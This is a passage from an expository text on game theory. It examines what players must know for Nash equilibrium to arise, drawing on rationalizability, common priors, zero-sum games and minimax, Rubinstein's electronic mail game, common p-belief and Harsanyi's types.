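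This result only partly helps someone who is unsure of another person's preferences. Ruth doesn't need common knowledge of payoffs, but she has to know what Carl expects her to do, which may be harder to find out than what he likes. Knowledge of payoffs and rationality sometimes determines that expectation. For example, if Carl knows that Ruth is selfish and rational, he must expect her to play Up. The question is how often such knowledge leads to a single expectation.

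### Common knowledge of payoffs and rationality

B. Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce answered this independently in 1984. They supposed that payoffs and rationality are common knowledge and asked what the players could then do. A rational player never chooses a strictly dominated action. Conversely, any action that no pure or mixed strategy strictly dominates is a best reply to some conjecture, so a rational player might choose it. The players can therefore cross out every dominated action, look for actions that are dominated in the smaller game that remains, cross those out too, and continue until nothing more goes. The actions left are the rationalizable ones. (With three or more players, this procedure allows a player to believe that the others' choices are linked.)

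If Ruth is selfish, the table of euros takes two rounds of elimination. The first removes Down, and the second removes Right, which is worse for Carl than Left once Down is gone. In the coordination game no strategy can be eliminated, because High is the best reply to High and Low is the best reply to Low. Ruth may choose High because she expects Carl to choose High, thinks that he expects her to choose High, thinks that he thinks she expects High, and so on. Carl may choose Low because he has the same chain of beliefs about Low. They then get 0 each, although payoffs and rationality are common knowledge and both have reasoned correctly, because they don't know each other's conjectures.

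Even a game with only one equilibrium can have the same problem. Perea discusses an example from a textbook by Roger Myerson. The payoffs below have the same pattern of best replies as that example.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3, 0 | 0, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Middle** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 3 | 0, 2 | 3, 0 |

Middle and Centre form the only Nash equilibrium, even with mixed strategies, yet all six actions are rationalizable. Row can defend Top by saying that she expects Left. She thinks that Column will play Left because he expects Bottom, that he expects Bottom because he thinks she expects Right, and that he thinks she expects Right because he thinks she thinks he expects Top. The chain is then back at Top, and it can repeat forever without either player acting irrationally.

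Perea found that this chain is odd because Row believes Column is wrong about what she expects. She expects Left but thinks that Column thinks she expects Right. She can't justify Top in any other way in this game, because Column will play Left only if he thinks Bottom fairly likely, and no single conjecture makes both Top and Bottom best replies for Row. She can justify Middle without attributing such an error to Column. In that case she expects Centre, thinks that Column expects Middle, and thinks that he is right about what she expects.

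This holds for two-player games in general. Suppose Row believes that Column is rational and right about her beliefs, and that he believes the same two things about her. Perea proves that any rational choice of hers is then a best reply in some Nash equilibrium. These conditions concern only Row's beliefs, so she can satisfy them without any contact with Column, even if he is irrational or has quite different ideas about her. But two people who each satisfy the conditions may have different equilibria in mind. In the coordination game, Ruth can satisfy them all and choose High while Carl satisfies them all and chooses Low, so the two fail to coordinate.

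Perea's theorem requires more certainty about payoffs. It assumes that Row is sure of both payoff functions, sure that Column is sure of them, and so on without end. She may be mistaken, but she believes the payoffs are common knowledge. The theorem doesn't cover a player who is unsure of her opponent's payoffs.

Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality*, take another route from rationalizability to equilibrium. They consider theories of which actions are plausible for each player, in a given game and in every smaller game formed by removing actions. Their main condition, inheritance, is that removing implausible actions leaves the plausible ones plausible. If each plausible action must also be a best reply to some belief about the opponent, the most permissive such theory is rationalizability. If all of a player's plausible actions must be best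 replies to the same belief, then in almost every two-player game the plausible actions are exactly those used in some Nash equilibrium.

In the coordination game, suppose a theory made only High plausible for Ruth and only Low plausible for Carl. Inheritance would let one remove Carl's High, and Ruth's High would have to remain plausible. But High would then give her 0 and Low would give her 1, so no belief could justify choosing High. Three theories survive, one for each equilibrium, and Brandl and Brandt regard the choice among them as a matter of convention. They also construct a game with a single equilibrium in which no theory meets both conditions, because different larger games impose conflicting requirements on the same smaller one. Their strongest result is for zero-sum games, where these difficulties almost always disappear. The approach replaces knowledge of the other player's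 rationality, but it still uses both payoff functions to determine what is plausible.

### Three or more players

Adding a third player creates two difficulties. Ruth and Matt may have different conjectures about Carl, in which case no single mixed strategy represents what they both expect of him. Matt may also think that Ruth's and Carl's choices are linked, because his conjecture is about pairs of actions, one for each of them.

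In one of Aumann and Brandenburger's examples, Ruth and Carl each show one side of a coin. She gets 1 if the coins match and he gets 1 if they don't. Matt can bet on a match, which pays him 3 if the coins match and nothing otherwise, or stay out and receive 2. His choice does not affect the other two. In the only Nash equilibrium, Ruth and Carl each show heads with probability 1/2. A bet is then worth 1.5 to Matt, so he stays out.

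Now suppose that Ruth and Carl each think the other equally likely to show heads or tails, while Matt believes that the coins will match with probability 3/4. A bet is worth 2.25 to him, so he bets. The payoffs, everyone's rationality and everyone's conjectures can all be common knowledge. Ruth and Carl know what Matt thinks and disagree with him. The players even agree that Ruth and Carl, taken separately, are each equally likely to show heads or tails, and that Matt will bet. But those three strategies are not an equilibrium, because Matt should stay out if the coins are independent.

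The players in this story have no common prior. People have a common prior if they could have started with the same probabilities and come to differ only by learning different things. If Ruth and Matt had a common prior, then given Matt's belief in a match, Ruth would have thought Carl more likely to choose heads when she had chosen heads, and more likely to choose tails when she had chosen tails. But she gives each a probability of 1/2 whichever she has chosen.

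Theorem B covers games with three or more players. It assumes a common prior, common knowledge of the conjectures, and only mutual knowledge of the payoffs and of rationality. Then everyone has the same conjecture about each player, and these conjectures form a Nash equilibrium. The proof generalizes the point about Ruth. If the conjectures are common knowledge, no player's conjecture can vary with the action that player has chosen. Under a common prior, each player's action therefore carries no information about the others' actions, so the actions are independent. The players agree in their conjectures because, by the main theorem of Aumann's 1976 paper, people with a common prior cannot "agree to disagree": if their probabilities for an event are common knowledge, the probabilities are equal. Once conjectures are independent and shared, the argument for two players applies.

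Mutual knowledge of the conjectures would not be enough, even with a common prior. Another of Aumann and Brandenburger's examples, retold here with cards, uses the same game. A dealer draws a card numbered 1, 2 or 3, with odds of 9 to 3 to 1, and shows it to Ruth and Carl only. Whatever the card, Ruth and Carl are each equally likely to show heads or tails. Matt then receives a hint.

| | Coins match | Coins differ |
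|---|---|---|
| **Card 1** | hint B | hint A |
| **Card 2** | hint C | hint B |
| **Card 3** | hint D | hint C |

After hint B, the odds that the coins match are 9 to 3, and after hint C they are 3 to 1. Matt thinks a match has probability 3/4 in both cases, so he bets. He also bets after hint D but stays out after hint A.

Suppose that the card is 2 and the coins match, so Matt gets hint C. Ruth and Carl know that he has B or C, which tells them his conjecture. He knows that the card is 2 or 3, and with either card they expect him to bet, so he knows theirs. Everyone knows all the conjectures, which are the same as before and still not an equilibrium. But not everyone knows that everyone knows them. As far as Ruth knows, Matt could have hint B. He would then think that the card is probably 1, in which case she would be unsure whether he will bet, so he would not know her conjecture. Aumann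 and Brandenburger note that adding what are in effect more cards can make this knowledge hold up to any chosen level before it fails.

### Doing without a common prior

Players who disagree as Matt and Ruth do can bet against each other. Suppose Matt wins 3 euros from Ruth if the coins match and pays her 5 if they don't. He expects to gain 3 × 3/4 − 5 × 1/4, which is 1 euro, and she expects to gain 5 × 1/2 − 3 × 1/2, also 1 euro. A common prior rules out every bet of this kind, including bets on private beliefs, which nobody could settle. *Consistency of beliefs and epistemic conditions for Nash and correlated equilibria* (Barelli, 2009) shows that a weaker condition, action-consistency, is enough. It corresponds to an absence of bets on events that people can verify, such as whether two coins match. Barelli also uses it to weaken Theorem B's common-knowledge requirement.

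Bach and Tsakas (2014), in *Pairwise epistemic conditions for Nash equilibrium*, go further by imposing conditions on only some pairs of players. The pairs must form a network that stays connected if any one player is removed. With four players, a ring is enough. Each player then shares the required knowledge only with two neighbours. Players on opposite sides of the ring may think each other irrational, so mutual knowledge of rationality is unnecessary in larger groups.

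Theorem B assumes only mutual knowledge of rationality, but Polak (1999), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium, and Common Knowledge of Rationality*, showed that common knowledge of rationality follows if payoffs and conjectures are both common knowledge. The players then attribute the same payoffs and conjectures to one another at every level of "he thinks that she thinks". An action that anyone considers possible is a best reply at one level, so it is a best reply at all of them, and no level includes irrational behaviour. Theorem B's assumption about rationality is therefore weaker than common knowledge only when payoffs are not common knowledge, which is usually the case when people are unsure of each other's preferences.

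Players' priors may matter more than their level of knowledge. *Characterizing Solution Concepts in Terms of Common Knowledge of Rationality* (Halpern and Moses, 2018) gives three results that all assume common knowledge of rationality and differ only in the prior. If players may have different priors, they can choose any rationalizable action, so common knowledge of rationality alone does not ensure equilibrium. With a common prior, their play forms a correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator draws a combination of actions, tells each player their own part, and nobody gains by disobeying. If the common prior also makes the players' actions independent, the result is a Nash equilibrium.

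Dekel and Gul doubt that assuming a common prior is justified. In a card game, the prior describes a real stage, before the deal, when all the players had the same information. Uncertainty about preferences usually has no such stage. Ruth could never have assigned probabilities to her own tastes before learning what they were, so the stage at which she and Carl are supposed to have agreed is hypothetical. Theorists can avoid the common prior by assuming directly that players treat their opponents' actions as independent and share the same conjectures about each opponent. Mutual knowledge is then enough. Aumann and Brandenburger find the independence assumption dubious. Dekel and Gul consider it no worse than a common prior, but neither assumption satisfies them. They have some doubts about Nash equilibrium for two players, because the players must know each other's conjectures, and "serious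 doubts" about how to interpret it for more than two. They advise caution in applying it until theories of learning and evolution provide a better foundation.

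## Why zero-sum games ask less of the players

Most of these doubts don't apply to two-player zero-sum games. A player can find an equilibrium strategy from her own payoffs alone, and it works equally well whichever equilibrium strategy the other player uses. But to know that it is an equilibrium strategy, she must know that their interests are exactly opposed, which depends on his preferences as well as hers.

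### The minimax theorem

If we keep Row's payoffs from Harsanyi's game and make Column's payoff in each cell the negative of Row's, one number per cell is enough to give both players' payoffs.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3 | 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1 | 2 |

With pure strategies, Row can guarantee 1 by playing Bottom, while Column can hold her to 2 by playing Right. Mixed strategies close this gap. Row's payoffs have not changed, so she can still guarantee 3/2 by playing Top with probability 1/4. If Column plays Left with probability q, Row gets 3q from Top and 2 − q from Bottom. Both equal 3/2 when q = 1/2, so Column can hold her to 3/2 by playing Left and Right with equal probability.

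Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 established that mixed strategies close the gap in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions:

maxₛ minₜ u₁(s, t) = minₜ maxₛ u₁(s, t).

The left side is Row's security level, and the right side is the lowest cap that Column can put on her payoff. The cap can't be below an amount that Row can guarantee, but it is hard to prove that the lowest cap is never above her security level. Game theorists call the common number the value of the game, v. They call Row's strategy optimal if it guarantees her at least v, and Column's optimal if it holds her to at most v.

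Osborne and Rubinstein (2001), in *Lecture 12*, connect the value to Nash equilibrium in a few lines:

- If both players use optimal strategies, Row gets at least v because of her own strategy and at most v because of Column's. She therefore gets exactly v. She can't get more by changing her strategy, and he can't push her lower by changing his, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium.
- Conversely, let an equilibrium pay Row some amount w. Column can't lower w by changing his strategy, so hers guarantees w, and w is at most v. Row can't raise w by changing hers, so his strategy caps her at w, and w is at least v. Hence w = v, and both strategies are optimal.

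Maximin, minimax and equilibrium strategies are therefore the same, and all equilibria give the same payoff. In the table above, Row plays Top with probability 1/4 under all three rules. In Harsanyi's original game, that probability was 1/4 under maximin and 4/5 under the other two.

Any optimal strategy for Row also forms an equilibrium with any optimal strategy for Column, a property called interchangeability. Suppose either player can end the game by passing, which gives Row 3/2. Passing is then optimal for both players, as are Row's mixture and Column's coin toss. All four combinations are equilibria, so the players don't need to agree on one. In the coordination game with High and Low, by contrast, Ruth and Carl got nothing when they chose actions from different equilibria.

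In a zero-sum game, Row's value depends only on what she can guarantee, so taking away one of her actions can never help her. Osborne and Rubinstein point out that it can help when the players' interests are not opposed, and the table of euros is an example. If Ruth is selfish and Carl loses half a unit of payoff for every euro he gets more than her, they play Up and Left and get 4 euros each. If the organiser publicly forbade Ruth to play Up, Carl would play Right and she would get 7 euros.

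### What Row has to know

Row can guarantee 3/2 without knowing that the game is zero-sum. Her maximin strategy is the same here as in Harsanyi's original game, so she doesn't need to know which of the two she is playing. If she learns that the game is zero-sum, she also learns that Column wants to hold her to 3/2, and that she shouldn't expect more from a capable opponent.

If Row knows her own payoffs and that Column's are the opposite, she can work out his. Column can work out hers in the same way. The players then have the mutual knowledge of payoffs that Theorem A requires. If it is also common knowledge that the game is zero-sum and that both players know their own payoffs, then the payoffs are common knowledge.

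Calling a game zero-sum makes a strong claim about what Column wants. Osborne and Rubinstein call a game strictly competitive if Row prefers one outcome to another exactly when Column prefers the second to the first. These opposed rankings are enough if the players use only pure strategies. If they randomize, their preferences between gambles must also be opposed. Their payoff scales don't have to match, since payoffs have no natural unit or zero point.

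With three players, knowing that the payoffs sum to zero is much less useful. Row could work out the total of the other two players' payoffs from her own, but not how it divides between them.

### Fixed sums of money

Von Neumann and Morgenstern set this difficulty aside in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) by assuming that everyone in the economy wants money and that money is identical with utility, even as a quantity. They called their position on utility "mainly opportunistic" because they wanted to concentrate on a different problem.

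Under that assumption, dividing ten euros is equivalent to a zero-sum game, because subtracting 5 from each player's payoff makes the sum zero. But people are often risk-averse, meaning they prefer a guaranteed amount to a gamble with the same average. A common model of this sets utility equal to the square root of the money received.

| Euros to Row and Column | Row's utility | Column's utility | Sum |
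|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 3.16 | 0 | 3.16 |
| 5 and 5 | 2.24 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 0 and 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

Row and Column rank the three divisions in opposite orders, but both prefer an even split to tossing a coin for the whole ten euros, since the toss has an expected utility of only 1.58. This common interest in avoiding the gamble remains however their utilities are rescaled.

This can change play considerably. Suppose Row receives all ten euros at Top and Left, the players split the money evenly at Bottom and Right, and Column receives everything in the other two cells. If utility equals money, Row plays Top with probability 1/3 under all three rules. With square-root utilities, her maximin probability rises to 0.41, while her minimax and equilibrium probability falls to 0.23. Her maximin strategy guarantees her an expected utility of 1.31, compared with only 0.72 for her equilibrium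 strategy. If she knew her own utilities and wrongly assumed that Column's were the opposite, she would still choose 0.41 and secure 1.31, but she would mistakenly think that this strategy was part of an equilibrium.

Caring about the other player doesn't always change what a player wants. Suppose Row and Column divide ten euros, and each values a euro for the other at half a euro for themselves. If Row receives x euros, her utility is x + (10 − x)/2, or 5 + x/2. Both players still want as much of the money as they can get, and their utilities always add up to 15.

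Dividing a fixed sum of money may not be a zero-sum game if the players care about equality. In *Introduction to game theory*, Osborne describes people whose utility is their own money minus β times the gap between the two amounts. If β = 0.6 and Row takes all ten euros, Row's utility is 4 and Column's is −6, while an even split gives each a utility of 5. Both players like the even split best, so even their rankings of the outcomes are no longer opposed.

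Some evidence suggests that people care about more than their own money in such divisions. Osborne reports an experiment that Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze ran with 42 economics students in Cologne. One student proposed how to divide a sum of between 4 and 10 marks, and another could accept the proposal or leave both with nothing. Over two sessions, students rejected almost 20 percent of the offers, giving up money to deny it to someone else. They may have disliked unequal shares. Osborne also considers the possibility that people bring habits from everyday dealings, where it helps to have a reputation for refusing low offers.

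Experimenters like to test the minimax theorem with games that can only end in a win or a loss, because players' attitudes to risk don't matter in them. With just two prizes, a single probability describes any gamble (Osborne and Rubinstein 2023, *Models in Microeconomic Theory*). A player who prefers winning to losing therefore prefers the gamble with the better chance of winning, however cautious or bold they are. If a win has utility 1 and a loss has utility 0, the two players' utilities always add up to 1. This assumes that both players want to win, which isn't true of a parent who hopes to lose to a child, since both then want the same outcome.

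Risk attitudes matter again when a game can end in a draw, because one player may prefer a certain draw to an even chance of winning or losing, while another prefers the gamble. They don't affect the basic result in chess or noughts and crosses, because the players see each other's moves and don't need to randomize. It is enough that the players rank the outcomes in opposite order. Osborne explains that in each of these games, either one player therefore has a strategy that guarantees a win, or both have strategies that guarantee at least a draw.

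### Ellsberg's reluctant duellist

In *Theory of the Reluctant Duelist* (1956), the economist Daniel Ellsberg questioned why a player should settle for a guarantee, even in a zero-sum game. If Row thinks Column will play Left with probability 3/4, Top gives her an expected payoff of 9/4, while her maximin mixture gives her only 3/2. If she thinks he will toss a fair coin, Top, Bottom and every mixture of them give her 3/2. No belief about Column's play makes her maximin mixture better than both Top and Bottom.

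The mixture does protect her if her belief is wrong. Ellsberg thought this protection suited a duellist who would rather not be fighting and wants only to lose as little as possible. According to *Daniel Ellsberg on the Ellsberg Paradox* (Zappia, 2015), such a player may have good reason to abandon maximin if she doubts that her adversary will use it. Ellsberg considered it "almost universal" for players to be uncertain about what others believe about them. Bernheim, one of the two economists who introduced rationalizability, later identified Ellsberg's article as the origin of a small literature that denied that rational players must play a Nash equilibrium.

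Von Neumann and Morgenstern had defended maximin by asking what happens to a player whose strategy is found out. If Row had to commit to a pure strategy and Column could see it before choosing, she would pick Bottom and get 1. If Column had to commit first, he would pick Right and she would get 2. But if they can commit to mixed strategies, Row gets 3/2 whoever goes first. A player with an optimal mixture loses nothing when the opponent discovers the probabilities, as long as the opponent doesn't also learn which action was drawn. Discovery matters even in a game played once, they argued, because if there were a convincing theory of how to play, the opponent would know it too and could use it to work out the player's strategy.

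Osborne and Rubinstein distinguish two interpretations of maximin. A player may use it out of caution, always assuming the worst, or because she expects her opponent to anticipate her choice and reply as well as possible. Ellsberg's criticism applies mainly to the first interpretation. The argument that a player will be found out relies on the second, and it is convincing when the opponent can follow the theory. If the opponent is a beginner known to favour Left, Row has a good reason to play Top.

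The epistemic reply is to assume more about what the players know. Under the conditions of Theorem A, the players' conjectures form an equilibrium, so in a zero-sum game each player's conjecture about the other is an optimal strategy. Row therefore can't expect Column to favour Left. But this doesn't give her a reason to randomize, because both of her actions are best replies when she expects Column to play each action with equal probability.

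*Rational Expectations in Games* (Aumann and Dreze, 2008) proves a related result about payoffs. If the players have common knowledge of rationality and a common prior, the only payoff a player can expect in a two-person zero-sum game is the value, which is 3/2 in this example. Whatever Row has learned, she can use her maximin strategy, so if she is rational she never expects less than 3/2. Likewise, Column never expects to lose more than 3/2. Under a common prior, what Row expects to gain on average equals what Column expects to lose on average, so both averages must be 3/2. Neither player can expect to do better than this in some situations, because they would then have to expect worse in others, which neither ever does.

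Without a common prior, Row could expect to get 3. She might be certain of Left because she thinks Column expects Bottom, and she could explain Column's expectation by an endless chain of beliefs like the one in Myerson's game. This is consistent with common knowledge of rationality. So Ellsberg's player can expect more than the value, but only if she starts from different probabilities than Column does or thinks he is irrational.

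### Can players know that their beliefs are correct?

Theorem A takes the players' knowledge of each other's conjectures as given. Ismail (2022), in *Mutual knowledge of rationality and correct beliefs in n-person games*, asks whether players could reason their way to correct beliefs instead. He assumes that each player knows the other is rational and has correct beliefs, but he doesn't specify what those beliefs are. A belief is correct if it matches the strategy the other player uses. A rational player must choose a best reply to her own belief and make the best possible use of everything else she knows, including that her opponent is rational and has a correct belief.

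These assumptions can contradict each other in a general-sum game. Suppose again that Ruth is selfish and Carl loses half a unit for every euro by which he is ahead. If Ruth always plays Up, Carl will correctly expect it and play Left, and she will get 4 euros. If she plays Down with probability just above 2/5, he will correctly expect that and play Right, and she will average about 7.6 euros. Since she knows how Carl will respond, she should play Down some of the time. But she then believes that he will play Right, and against Right she gets 8 euros from Up and only 7 from Down. To play a best reply to that belief, she must always play Up, which makes Carl's belief incorrect.

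Ismail proves the inconsistency using another two-player game of this kind, with only one Nash equilibrium, and extends the result to any number of players. He also describes two people who want to meet but prefer different places. Each reasons that the other will correctly anticipate their choice and follow, so they go to different places. The assumptions are consistent in some general-sum games, for example when every player has a strictly dominant action.

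The contradiction disappears in a two-player zero-sum game. If Row knows that Column will correctly anticipate her strategy and play his best reply, she knows she will get the least that strategy can yield. She therefore chooses a maximin strategy, and Column does too, by the same reasoning. Their strategies are best replies to each other, so both players can be rational and correct. This is the argument from being found out, except that each player knows the opponent will anticipate their strategy instead of just imagining that the opponent discovers it.

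Ismail's impossibility result seems to conflict with Aumann and Brandenburger, who found that any Nash equilibrium can arise among players who know each other's payoffs, conjectures and rationality. The two results differ in what Ruth assumes would happen if she chose differently. In Aumann and Brandenburger's, she takes Carl's conjecture as fixed and chooses a best reply to her own conjecture. In Ismail's, she assumes that Carl's belief would be correct whatever she did, so it would change with her choice. It is reasonable to reject this assumption, because the two choose simultaneously and her choice can't influence his belief. But in a zero-sum game both ways of reasoning are compatible with the same optimal strategies, so the players don't have to choose between them.

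### Equilibrium actions without knowledge of rationality

Brandl and Brandt answer Ellsberg without assuming that the players know each other to be rational. Their theories of which actions are plausible must meet the two conditions described earlier. The first is inheritance. The second, which they call rationality, is that a single belief must justify all of a player's plausible actions.

Rationality alone permits too many theories. For instance, a theory might have each player treat all of the opponent's available actions as equally likely. In one of Brandl and Brandt's examples, Row's payoffs are 1, 2 in the top row and 4, −2 in the bottom row, and Column's are the negatives of these. On this theory, Row plays Top and Column plays Right, so Bottom is implausible. But once Bottom is removed, Column prefers Left, where he loses 1 instead of 2. Right, which was plausible in the full game,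 is now implausible, so the theory violates inheritance.

The two conditions together can exclude an action that looks attractive against a weak opponent. In the game at the start of this section, let Row have a third action, Gamble, which gives her 4 against Left and −2 against Right. If Column tosses a fair coin, Gamble has an expected payoff of 1, less than the 3/2 from Top or Bottom, so it isn't part of the equilibrium. It is still rationalizable, because it is Row's best reply when she thinks the probability of Left is above 2/3. Suppose Gamble were plausible under some theory.

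1. Left must then be plausible for Column. Otherwise one could remove it, and against Right alone Gamble is Row's worst action.
2. All of Row's plausible actions must be best replies to one belief. Any belief that justifies Gamble gives Left a probability of at least 2/3, which makes Bottom worse than Gamble. Bottom is therefore implausible.
3. If one removes Bottom, Left must remain plausible. But Column now does better with Right whether Row plays Top or Gamble, so Left can't be plausible.

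This contradiction rules out Gamble. Brandl and Brandt prove that in almost every two-player zero-sum game exactly one theory satisfies both conditions, and its plausible actions are those that the players use with positive probability in the game's only equilibrium. If a player had two optimal strategies, any average of them would also be optimal, so the game would have infinitely many equilibria. Except in games with special coincidences among the payoffs, the number of equilibria is finite, so there can be only one. Games made smaller by removing actions also have only one equilibrium, which prevents the conflicts between larger games that can arise when the players' interests are not opposed.

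The players no longer need to know that their opponent is rational, but they must share the understanding that removing implausible actions leaves judgments of plausibility unchanged. Ellsberg's duellist may not accept this. If she has watched Column play Left nine times out of ten, Gamble gives her an expected payoff of 3.4 and Top gives her 2.7. Yet the theorem excludes Gamble, even though it doesn't limit how often Column may play Left.

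The two conditions leave only the equilibrium probabilities undetermined. In the game with only Top and Bottom, all four actions are plausible, so the theorem excludes none of them, and Row's one-quarter probability of playing Top still has to come from the guarantee.

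## Why common knowledge of payoffs is hard to have

Players who know that their interests are exactly opposed can work out each other's payoffs from their own. In other games, they have to learn about each other's preferences in a different way. An organiser can make the table of euros common knowledge by reading it aloud to Ruth and Carl together, but neither of them learns from this how the other feels about finishing 5 euros ahead.

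Carl could tell Ruth his payoffs. Suppose she loses half a unit for every euro of advantage, and he assures her that he does too. If this is true, he has a reason to say it, since he would rather they got 7 each than 4 each. But a selfish Carl has a reason to say the same thing, because if Ruth believes him and plays Down, he can play Left and take 8 euros. His words alone are therefore no evidence, and she needs something a selfish Carl would have been unlikely to produce, such as his answers to a questionnaire he filled in before he knew what it was for.

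That evidence must then become common knowledge too, which can happen at once if Ruth and Carl read the questionnaire together. If Ruth reads it elsewhere and sends Carl a message about it, he has to confirm that he got her message, she has to confirm that she got his confirmation, and so on without end. Two players can be in equilibrium without common knowledge of payoffs, but the lack of it can keep them in a bad equilibrium.

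### The electronic mail game

Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, showed that a long exchange of confirmations can fail badly. Ruth and Carl will play game a with probability 0.51 or game b with probability 0.49, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*. Rubinstein used letters for the payoffs, and the numerical payoffs here fit his conditions.

| **Game a** | A | B |
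|---|---|---|
| **A** | 2, 2 | 0, −4 |
| **B** | −4, 0 | 0, 0 |

| **Game b** | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0, 0 | 0, −4 |
| **B** | −4, 0 | 2, 2 |

The players do best if both choose A in game a and both choose B in game b. A is safe in either game because it never brings less than 0, while a player who chooses B alone loses 4. In game b, B is therefore worth choosing only if the other player chooses it with probability at least 2/3.

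Only Ruth learns which game it is. If it is game b, her computer automatically sends a message to Carl's. His computer confirms receipt, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1 in 10 chance of getting lost, and the exchange stops when a message is lost. Each player then sees how many messages their own computer has sent, and chooses an action.

1. Ruth sees 0, so she knows it is game a. A is never worse than B there, and it is better if Carl might play A. Suppose she plays A.
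2. Carl sees 0. Either it is game a, which has probability 0.51, or it is game b and Ruth's message went astray, which has probability 0.49 × 0.1, or 0.049. He therefore gives game a a probability of about 0.91. Ruth plays A in that game, so Carl plays A.
3. Ruth sees 1. She knows it is game b, but no confirmation has come. Either her message went astray, with probability 0.1, or it arrived and Carl's reply went astray, with probability 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. The chance that he never got it is thus 0.1/0.19, about 0.53, and in that case he sees 0 and plays A. B gives her at most 2 × 0.47 − 4 × 0.53, about −1.2, while A gives her 0. She plays A.
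4. Carl sees 1. He knows it is game b and knows that Ruth knows it. But the chance that his own reply went astray is again about 0.53, in which case Ruth sees 1 and plays A. So he plays A.

The same reasoning applies to a player who sees 2, 3 or 300. Both players choose A however many messages have arrived, just as they would if the computers were not connected. In game b, they therefore get 0 each instead of 2. A more reliable network would not help, because even if only one message in a million is lost, a player waiting for a reply still thinks it slightly more likely that their last message was lost than that the reply was.

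Both players choosing A is a Nash equilibrium of game b, so this outcome is consistent with Aumann and Brandenburger's theorem. Both players always choosing B is also an equilibrium, but it requires Ruth to play B in game a, where she can never gain by doing so. Rubinstein called the example paradoxical because many statements of the form "Ruth knows that Carl knows that Ruth knows" can be true without changing what the players do. In *Faulty Communication*, Morris (2000) found that the result still holds when the messages are timed more realistically, and that it extends to larger groups whose members meet publicly but never all at once.

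### Near-certainty at every level

Rubinstein's players can be completely certain through many levels of "she knows that he knows", but at the next level they assign a probability of at most one half. Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, proposed a different approximation to common knowledge. An event is common p-belief if everyone gives it probability at least p, everyone gives probability at least p to everyone's doing so, and so on without end. If p is 0.95, for example, the players may have some doubt at every level, but never more than 5%.

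An equivalent definition avoids the endless list. An event is p-evident if, whenever it happens, everyone gives it probability at least p. A fact is common p-belief when a p-evident event has happened and that event leads everyone to give the fact probability at least p.

Suppose the organiser replaces the computers with a crackling loudspeaker. The players are told nothing in advance, but if the game is b, the organiser announces it, and each player independently hears the announcement with probability 0.95. When both have heard it, each is certain that the game is b and 95 percent sure that the other heard too. The event that both heard is therefore 0.95-evident, and game b is common 0.95-belief. If Ruth hears the announcement and expects Carl to play B when he hears it, B gives her 2 × 0.95 − 4 × 0.05, or 1.7, while A gives her 0. A player who hears nothing thinks the game is very probably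 a and plays A. These strategies form an equilibrium in which each player's average payoff is 1.81, compared with 1.02 with electronic mail.

With electronic mail, Ruth may know that Carl knows that she knows which game it is, and still do worse than with the loudspeaker, where she never knows that he knows. After any number of messages, each player thinks the probability that the other received the latest one is only 0.47, so game b is never common p-belief for any p of 1/2 or more. Rubinstein's result is consistent with Monderer and Samet's, because players can be certain at many levels without being nearly certain at all levels.

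*The Robustness of Equilibria to Incomplete Information* (Kajii and Morris, 1997) built on Monderer and Samet's general result. Suppose it is very likely that the players have common p-belief, with p close to 1, that a certain game's payoffs apply. Then, for each Nash equilibrium of that game, the players have a way of playing that is close to it. If the equilibrium is strict, meaning that each player's action is the only best reply to the others' actions, they can follow it exactly whenever they have this common p-belief. Otherwise, their way of playing may be an approximate equilibrium, in which players could gain a little by changing their actions.

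The beliefs have to be about what both players think. *Approximate common knowledge revisited* (Morris, 1999) shows this with an example of six equally likely states. In state 3, Ruth knows the state, while Carl knows only that it is 1, 3 or 4. In state 1, Ruth could not tell whether the state was 1 or 2. Suppose some fact is true in states 1, 2 and 3. In state 3, Ruth is certain of the fact, Carl gives it probability 2/3, he gives probability 2/3 to her believing it, and every longer statement that alternates between them in this way also holds at a threshold of 0.6. But only in state 3 do both believe that both believe the fact, and Carl gives state 3 a probability of 1/3, so the fact is not common 0.6-belief.

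### Harsanyi's types

People are often unsure what others want, and no announcement will change that. According to Kajii and Morris, critics before the late 1960s could object that every conclusion of game theory depended on common knowledge of payoffs. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, answered them by treating the players' uncertainty as part of a larger game.

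In Harsanyi's model, a lottery first assigns each player a type, which determines the player's payoff function and beliefs about the other players' types. Each player learns only their own type, but they all know the lottery's probabilities, which Harsanyi called the basic probability distribution. A strategy specifies what a player would do as each type, and a Nash equilibrium of the game that starts with the lottery gives a Bayesian Nash equilibrium of the original game.

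Suppose Ruth and Carl are each selfish or fair, where a fair player loses half a unit for every euro of advantage. Each is fair with probability 1/2, independently of the other, and this is common knowledge. Cooperating means Down for Ruth and Right for Carl. A selfish player never cooperates. As before, a fair player should cooperate if the other will do so with probability above 2/5.

If all fair players cooperate, that probability is 1/2, so this is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. Two fair players who meet get 7 each, while a fair player who meets a selfish one gets 3. Nobody cooperating is also an equilibrium, since a fair player who cooperated alone would get 3 instead of 4. In a third equilibrium, fair players cooperate with probability 4/5. But if each player were fair with probability only 3/10, the probability of cooperation could never reach 2/5, so nobody would cooperate in any equilibrium,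 and two fair players who met would get 4 each.

The players no longer need to know each other's payoffs, but they now need common knowledge of the estimate that half of all people are fair. A fair player should cooperate only if the other player is at least 40 percent likely to cooperate. Suppose that Ruth and Carl are both fair and both think that half of all people are, but Ruth suspects that Carl may put the figure at 30 percent, in which case he won't cooperate even if he is fair. Since she thinks Carl is only 50 percent likely to be fair, she should cooperate only if she is at least 80 percent sure that a fair Carl would share her estimate and cooperate. Carl may have the same worry about her.

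Harsanyi's model can address this worry by distinguishing more types, such as a fair Carl who says one-half and a fair Carl who says 3/10. But the distribution of these new types must then be common knowledge. In 1985, the economists Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir showed that this process can be completed by constructing a set of types that includes every coherent combination of beliefs about payoffs, beliefs about those beliefs, and so on. In practice, economists almost always use a handful of types and assume it is common knowledge that there are no others.

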